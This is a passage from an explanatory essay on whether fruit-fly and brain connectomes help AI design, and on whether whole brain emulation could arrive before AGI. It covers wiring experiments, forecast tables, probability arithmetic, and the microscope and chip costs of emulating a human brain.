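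Developers elsewhere are now using the data. *BioNIC* (2026) draws on it to design an image classifier. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of the data help networks learn simple decision tasks. It compared eleven versions on three tasks, training each 20 times. The largest improvement came from setting the networks' starting weights according to how closely the activity of pairs of neurons matched. Researchers can measure this in a living mouse without a wiring diagram. Using the neurons' real positions also helped.

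Assigning the starting weights to different neurons made no significant difference. But replacing them with random draws from the same overall distribution reduced performance, so the networks benefited from some pattern in the values.

### An algorithm from the fly's sense of smell

A fly has about 50 types of odour receptor, so an odour reaches its memory centre, the mushroom body, as roughly 50 numbers. The signals spread to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which adds up around six inputs that look randomly chosen. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% or so. The cells still active serve as a tag for the odour, and similar odours get overlapping tags.

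In 2017, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha turned this circuit into a method for similarity search, which means finding the items in a database that most resemble a given one. Programs often do this by giving similar items similar short codes. Locality-sensitive hashing, a standard method, usually calculates a few random combinations of the numbers that describe an item. The fly's method calculates many more combinations but keeps only the largest values.

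In a search of handwritten digits with codes of length four, the fly's method raised average precision from 16.0% to 44.8%, though the gain was smaller with longer codes. Its sparse connections also cut the computation for the random combinations about 20-fold. The comparison somewhat favored the fly's method, because its codes recorded which four cells were most active as well as how active they were.

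Others have built on the method. Ryali and colleagues (2020) learned the connections from data instead of leaving them random. Liang and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical version of the mushroom body to learn representations of words, as cited in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026). The method is still specialised, however, and large search systems mostly use other techniques.

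Dasgupta and colleagues published their work seven years before the first connectome of a whole fly brain. They needed to know roughly how many cells and inputs there were, that the inputs looked random, and what the inhibitory neuron did, so a complete list of synapses would have added little.

### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

Several groups have since tried using the fly's actual connections. Cho and colleagues kept the male fly's 25.6 million connections between pairs of neurons, ignored the synapse counts, and let training set the strength of each connection. Jin, Zhu and colleagues trained a network with the female fly's wiring to control a simulated body (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, 2026). Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo attached a model of the eye to the fly's connectome and trained the network to classify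 pictures (*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, 2026).

| Study | Task | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Adding two numbers, with sums up to 100 | 92.8% correct | 67.9% correct |
| Cho and colleagues | Matching sentences to the order of two touches on the legs | 61.6% correct | 44.2% correct |
| Jin and colleagues | Steering through the sharpest turn | 8.3° error | 13.6° error |
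| Correig-Fraga and colleagues | Telling circles from stars | 64% correct | 70% correct |

The first three rows used the stricter kind of shuffle described earlier. In the last row, neurons kept only their number of outgoing connections.

The addition result is striking because flies did not evolve to do sums, but two-way connections, a fairly generic feature of the wiring, might explain it. About 30% of the connections in the real network have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% after shuffling. An engineer could add two-way connections to any network without using a connectome. Cho and colleagues suggest testing shuffles that preserve this feature of the wiring.

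Correig-Fraga and colleagues found that the fly's wiring did better than shuffled networks with the same mix of connection lengths. It did worse than networks with more long connections, even when the researchers removed enough of these connections to match the fly's total wiring length. Long axons use energy and space in a fly, but a simulated connection usually takes about the same amount of computation whatever its length in the fly. Much of what makes the fly's wiring efficient may therefore be of little use in software.

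### Fair comparisons

Dhiman found that an apparent advantage of real wiring came mostly from starting values already trained on that wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, identifies a related problem with settings that a connectome doesn't specify, such as how easily each type of neuron fires. Researchers often adjust these settings until the network with real wiring works, then use the same settings for networks with shuffled wiring. This makes the real wiring look better even if both kinds of network perform equally well on average across settings, because the settings were chosen to suit the real one.

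Liu compared real and shuffled connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons in a model of the fly's mushroom body. The real wiring scored 9 percentage points higher, whether the settings were tuned to it or tuned separately for each network. But it scored 9 points lower when Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies. With the mix of active cells that the recordings imply, the network with the real wiring failed to learn at all, which suggests a fault in the model. For AI, separate tuning is the most relevant test, because engineers can use any settings that work.

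Results conflict on whether the fly's compass, a circuit that tracks the animal's heading, depends on its real wiring. Liu found that the network needed the real layout to hold a stable memory of the heading under every tuning method. In a small pilot, however, *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found that once training had adjusted their connection strengths, heavily shuffled networks held a heading for 40 steps as well as the real one did. Training may compensate for the wrong wiring, at least briefly.

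Shuffling can also move strong connections, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the wiring from that of the weights. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) separates these effects in networks based on MRI maps of human brains, which show connections between regions but not synapses. Liu reports that the placement of weights explained 28 to 75% of the advantage of adult wiring, and that a matched artificial network did as well as newborn wiring.

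### Cell types or every synapse?

Liu's mushroom body results suggest that, for the memory task tested, a developer would need to copy the cell types and the rules for connecting them, but not every synapse. Keeping the dopamine neurons for reward and punishment separate improved learning in 88% of the settings where the model worked, and mixing them never did better. Shuffling individual Kenyon cells within their subtypes made no clear difference in 97% of all settings, and rewiring their odour inputs made none in 99%.

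Wiring rules may have to specify cells' relative positions as well as their types. In Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system, the average wiring between cell types was not enough. Adding relative position might be enough, because the circuit repeats across the eye.

*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) describes image-recognition models that borrow only broad features of the fly's visual system, such as separate channels for increases and decreases in light. The large model identified 66.3% of images on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, compared with 69.3% for ResNet18, a small conventional network. The fly-based model had a third as many parameters as ResNet18 but needed four times as much computing per image. Borrowing general features can produce a workable design, but this one is not clearly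 better than existing ones.

Researchers can find connection rules without mapping a whole mammalian brain, but they still have to trace every synapse in some pieces of tissue. The fly connectomes and a few cubic millimetres of cortex could reveal many of the common patterns. But a learning algorithm also needs rules for changing the connections, so recordings of synapses during learning would probably help AI developers more than a much larger map.

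## Could brain emulation arrive before AGI built by other means?

A human brain running as software could do the same cognitive work as a person, so it would be AGI in the sense used so far. It would need to learn, because most jobs require remembering what happened on previous days. The task is easier because the emulation wouldn't have to be a copy of any particular person.

### The case for a separate route

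Brain emulation would copy a system that already works, whereas a new AGI design might not work. Copying a brain might also take less theory than designing a mind. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that emulation depends more on technology and less on theoretical insight than AI does. Researchers would still need accurate models of neurons.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect that neurons will be simple enough to model. He argues that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be well insulated from the rest of its chemistry. He points out that this insulation has already allowed engineers to build artificial ears and eyes. Byrnes (2023) quotes this argument in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*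 and then disputes it.

These implants are fairly weak evidence, because they send their signals to a living brain, which can learn to interpret even crude ones. A copy would have no living brain to make up for its errors. Hanson is also arguing about whether emulation is possible, not when it will arrive, and in this passage he allows up to a thousand years for people to understand in detail how brain cells process signals.

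Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues that emulation is worth pursuing in case current AI stalls. He starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who estimated that the effective computing power behind the best AI models would grow about 100,000-fold in four years through more spending, better chips and better algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected progress to slow sharply after the early 2030s, because spending can't keep growing as fast once a single computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If AGI has not arrived by then, Koene reasons, further scaling would probably cost more than hiring human researchers, and the missing ideas might have to come from the brain.

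Koene recommends emulation over neuroscience in general because intelligence may depend on how brain regions that use different algorithms work together. Someone who studied only the visual cortex would miss this. An emulation built from one animal's circuits would also let researchers follow a single thought from beginning to end.

The possibility that AI research will stall for lack of ideas is a good reason to study the brain but a weaker reason to emulate it. One good idea from neuroscience could restart progress as soon as someone published it, long before a complete emulation ran. Emulation would reach AGI first only if the stall lasted for decades and brain research produced no usable algorithm in that time. AI research also shows no sign of stalling yet.

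A ban could hold AI back for longer. In a thought experiment in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine that AI causes several catastrophes in the late 2030s and governments prohibit any system more advanced than the best one from 2030. The ban doesn't cover emulation, which by 2080 has become the most promising path to AGI. But they also say that detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades, "if ever". A real ban might also cover emulation, since each copy would need tens of thousands of AI chips, which regulators would probably be watching.

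### Would understanding come first?

Byrnes doubts that anyone will copy a brain without first understanding it. He contrasts two kinds of program. The first lists every neuron with its properties and connections, and produces a mind that nobody can explain. The second uses readable learning algorithms, like ordinary AI software, and a scan supplies the numbers that hold one person's knowledge. Byrnes thinks only the second is achievable. But anyone who could write it could also train its algorithms on other data instead, which would produce AGI without copying anyone.

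His main reason is that the first version of any detailed brain model will be wrong. Developers who don't know what a circuit is for can't tell which faults matter or where to look for them. For example, researchers took about twenty years to explain how the neurons that make the hormone oxytocin synchronise. These neurons fire together in bursts every few minutes while a mother suckles her young, and each burst triggers the release of milk. The explanation took that long even though the cells were unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. Part of the answer was that the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals.

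Some neurons also respond to events from hours earlier. Animals learn to avoid a new food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. Byrnes cites a study that found two molecular changes in the cortex beginning 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, one lasting about three hours and the other eight. These changes probably let the brain connect the taste with the later sickness. An experimenter who recorded only the previous few seconds of a neuron's inputs might be unable to make sense of its behaviour.

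Byrnes chose these examples because they are difficult, so they don't show that most circuits are difficult. Shiu's fly model predicted several feeding and grooming responses with one adjustable number and no theory of how the circuits worked. But the researchers could trace the causes of its errors because they already knew a lot about how flies feed, and nobody knows as much about most of the human brain.

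Koene has moved towards Byrnes's position. In an interview on the podcast *Brain Inspired*, he said that people need to understand how a human hippocampus works to check a model of one. A scan would supply the details of each person's hippocampus, so they would not need a separate theory for each one.

The best reply to Byrnes is that a complete scan could exist before anyone understands the brain. If researchers then worked out the brain's algorithms, they could load the scanned values, and emulation would arrive at almost the same time as brain-like AGI. Byrnes supports mapping the human connectome partly because both approaches need it, and he thinks it is probably the slowest and most expensive step. But even if copies came first, he expects other brain-like AGI to follow within a couple of years, because the algorithms would be hard to keep secret. Once researchers understood the algorithms,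 they might also find that the scan had missed something essential. By the estimates given earlier, a complete human scan is decades away.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that an emulation project would produce many useful parts before it produced a whole brain. For instance, AI developers could use an accurate model of a neuron's learning rule even if the rest of the project failed. The essay also warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in a brain model. The result might act like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually drift from human behaviour as its artificial learning rules took over. If such a hybrid became AGI, it would be hard to say which route had succeeded. But wiring maps have given AI developers very little to date, so emulation research may speed up AI less than the essay suggests.

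### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecast dates for AGI have become much earlier in recent years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, then checked and revised it.

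The table compares three sources. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023. Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Forecast | What would count | Median date |
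|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes tests of language, maths and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system that passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
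| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI had arrived.

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differences in definition. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two similar-sounding goals. A single copied person would not meet the institute's definition, since nobody outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, so its dates may be too late.

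Forecasts for emulation give later dates than most of these. Schons, writing for Asimov Press in January 2026, expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If he and Metaculus are both right, AGI will arrive at about the same time as the first emulated fly. His optimistic date for a human brain is the late 2040s, so human brain emulation and AGI would arrive close together only if emulation met that date and AGI took as long as the institute's forecasters expect.

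The researcher known as davidad has a more ambitious plan, which he said in 2023 might deliver human emulations before 2040, "given unlimited funding". Because of that condition, the date is better understood as a claim about what might be technically possible than as a forecast. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, he gave a 70% chance that proteins in neurons' membranes would be an obstacle. A scan might have to measure dozens of kinds of these proteins, and he wasn't sure that fluorescent labels could distinguish so many.

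*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that human brain emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI, which its author expects within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The emulation dates come from Schons, so they don't independently confirm Schons's forecast, and the AGI dates are the author's own judgement. The conclusion still holds for most of the forecasts in the table. The AI model Claude helped write the essay and produced most of the appendices, so the calculations need checking.

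### How much would a second route add to a forecast?

Suppose other kinds of AI have a probability p of reaching AGI by a given year, and emulation has a probability q. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose p = 0.6 and q = 0.05. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.62. Emulation adds two percentage points instead of five, because in most cases where it succeeds, AGI has also arrived by another route. If the original forecast were rising by four points a year, adding emulation would bring its dates forward by about six months.

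Including emulation raises a forecast more when other routes look less promising. With the same q, a forecast of 0.2 rises to 0.24, but a forecast of 0.9 rises only to 0.905.

With the same numbers, the chance that emulation comes first by that year is between 2% and 5%. There is a 2% chance that emulation succeeds and other AI doesn't, and a 3% chance that both succeed, in which case either could be first. For a year around 2040, even a q of 5% would be generous, because Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s.

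The routes are not really independent, because AI speeds up connectomics. Better AI traces neurons more accurately, and it could also help to build brain models and run experiments. Emulation is therefore most likely to succeed early in futures where AI has advanced quickly, and in many of those AGI would already exist. A better formula uses q′, the chance of emulation by that year if every other route has failed:

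p + (1 − p)q′

If q′ is only 0.02, the total is 0.608. But a stall or a ban could also raise q′ by sending money and engineers to emulation. If q′ is 0.10, the total is 0.64. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, the total must lie between 0.60 and 0.65 however the two routes affect each other. A small change in the forecast for other AI would change the total more than any difference within this range.

### How soon could emulation follow AGI?

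AI would speed up some steps of an emulation project much more than others. In the discussion of davidad's plan, the easiest step to automate is tracing neurons, which AI already does. The next easiest is modelling the traced network, followed by microscopes that automatically select areas to image more closely, and then engineering the microscopes themselves. The hardest is planning how to manufacture thousands of microscopes cheaply and keep them running.

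Finding out what a model lacks would also be difficult. If a simulated brain doesn't match the animal, the fault could be in the software, the scan or the experiment, and AI assistants could check all of these at once. But the cause could also be some part of the biology that nobody had thought to measure, which would take new experiments to find. Schons doubts that AI's gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. For instance, if software work took 80% of the time and AI made it instant, the project would be only five times faster.

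*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long the physical steps would take even with help from a superintelligent AI.

| Step | Estimated time | Why it is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how neurons change | At least several months | Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature |
| Testing the process on mice | At least several months | Each round of scanning and testing takes about two months |
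| Preparing human tissue | Several weeks | Gels have to set and chemicals have to soak in |
| Imaging a human brain | One year with 16,000 microscopes | The number of microscopes |

The essay estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. The six-month schedule allows at most a couple of months for scanning the human brain, which would require around 100,000 microscopes. According to the essay, the world currently makes a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year.

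The figure of 16,000 microscopes is itself optimistic because it is based on the hypothetical combination of LICONN and ExA-SPIM described earlier, whose images would be too coarse for the thinnest axons.

Two figures in the appendix are also wrong. Claude's plan divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks, each 1 mm wide, and gives their expanded width as 16 cm. Sixteenfold expansion would make each block 16 mm wide, so the gel being processed at any time would fill about 26 litres, not 26 cubic metres. The plan also allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but LICONN took that long to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. If 16,000 microscopes finished in a year, each would spend about five days on a block. This second error doesn't affect the one-year estimate, which uses the correct imaging speed.

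The cutting may be a bigger problem than either mistake. The blocks are more than three times as thick as the thickest slices that LICONN's developers expanded. Cutting a human brain this way would create about 3.6 square metres of cut surface, and software would have to match every severed axon across the cuts.

The cost of learning how neurons change is also very uncertain. Researchers would grow a neuron, stimulate it, and destroy it to measure its molecules. The essay estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many a model needs. Simulating the molecules instead would currently cost far more. One simulation of ten seconds of chemistry in a single dendritic spine took about ten days on one supercomputer node.

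A year is therefore a plausible minimum but not a plausible forecast. If it took two years to build the microscopes, one or two to test the process on mice, and one to scan a human brain, the project would take four or five years even if nothing went seriously wrong. AGI that only matched human experts might take much longer than a superintelligence. A superintelligence might invent a faster method, but the essay's author doubts that any method could get petabytes of fine detail out of a living brain without damaging it.

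### How many copies could AI hardware run?

Memory would probably limit the number of copies. Storing a human brain's synapses at 16 bytes each takes about 34,000 H100 chips, as calculated earlier, and long-term plasticity could double that. The essay uses a lower figure of 20,000 chips, which assumes developers could store numbers at lower precision and delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after these changes. The ferret study described earlier gives reason to doubt that it would, because the strong synapses alone did not predict what a neuron responded to.

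The essay takes its projections of chip supply from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The scenario projects that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later.

| Model | H100s per copy | Copies on 1% of chips, end of 2026 | Copies on 1% of chips, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak synapses deleted | 20,000 | 20 | 50 |
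| All synapses, no long-term plasticity | 34,000 | 12 | 29 |
| All synapses, with long-term plasticity | 68,000 | 6 | 15 |

All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could together run only about 600 to 2,000 brain copies. There would be many more chips by the time a scan existed. But the projection of chip growth is based on speed, so it would overstate the number of copies if memory grew more slowly than speed.

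The essay also estimates a limit on how fast the copies could think, at around five times human speed. All the chips have to finish each 0.1-millisecond step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds per step at full speed. Running ten times faster than a real brain would leave only 10 microseconds per step. The fivefold limit is 600 times faster than the 2024 Fudan simulation, but it would disappoint supporters of davidad's plan, who hope to speed up AI safety research by running copies of the researchers faster.

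At $2 per chip per hour, a copy running on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so even if the copy ran at five times human speed, its work would cost 40 times as much as the professional's. According to the essay, the same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, each of which can usually serve many people at once.

Developers might reduce the cost by training a smaller neural network to imitate a running copy. The result would be a simulation by the definition given at the start. It might match the copy's responses over a few seconds, but nobody knows whether it would still think like the original after months of new experience.
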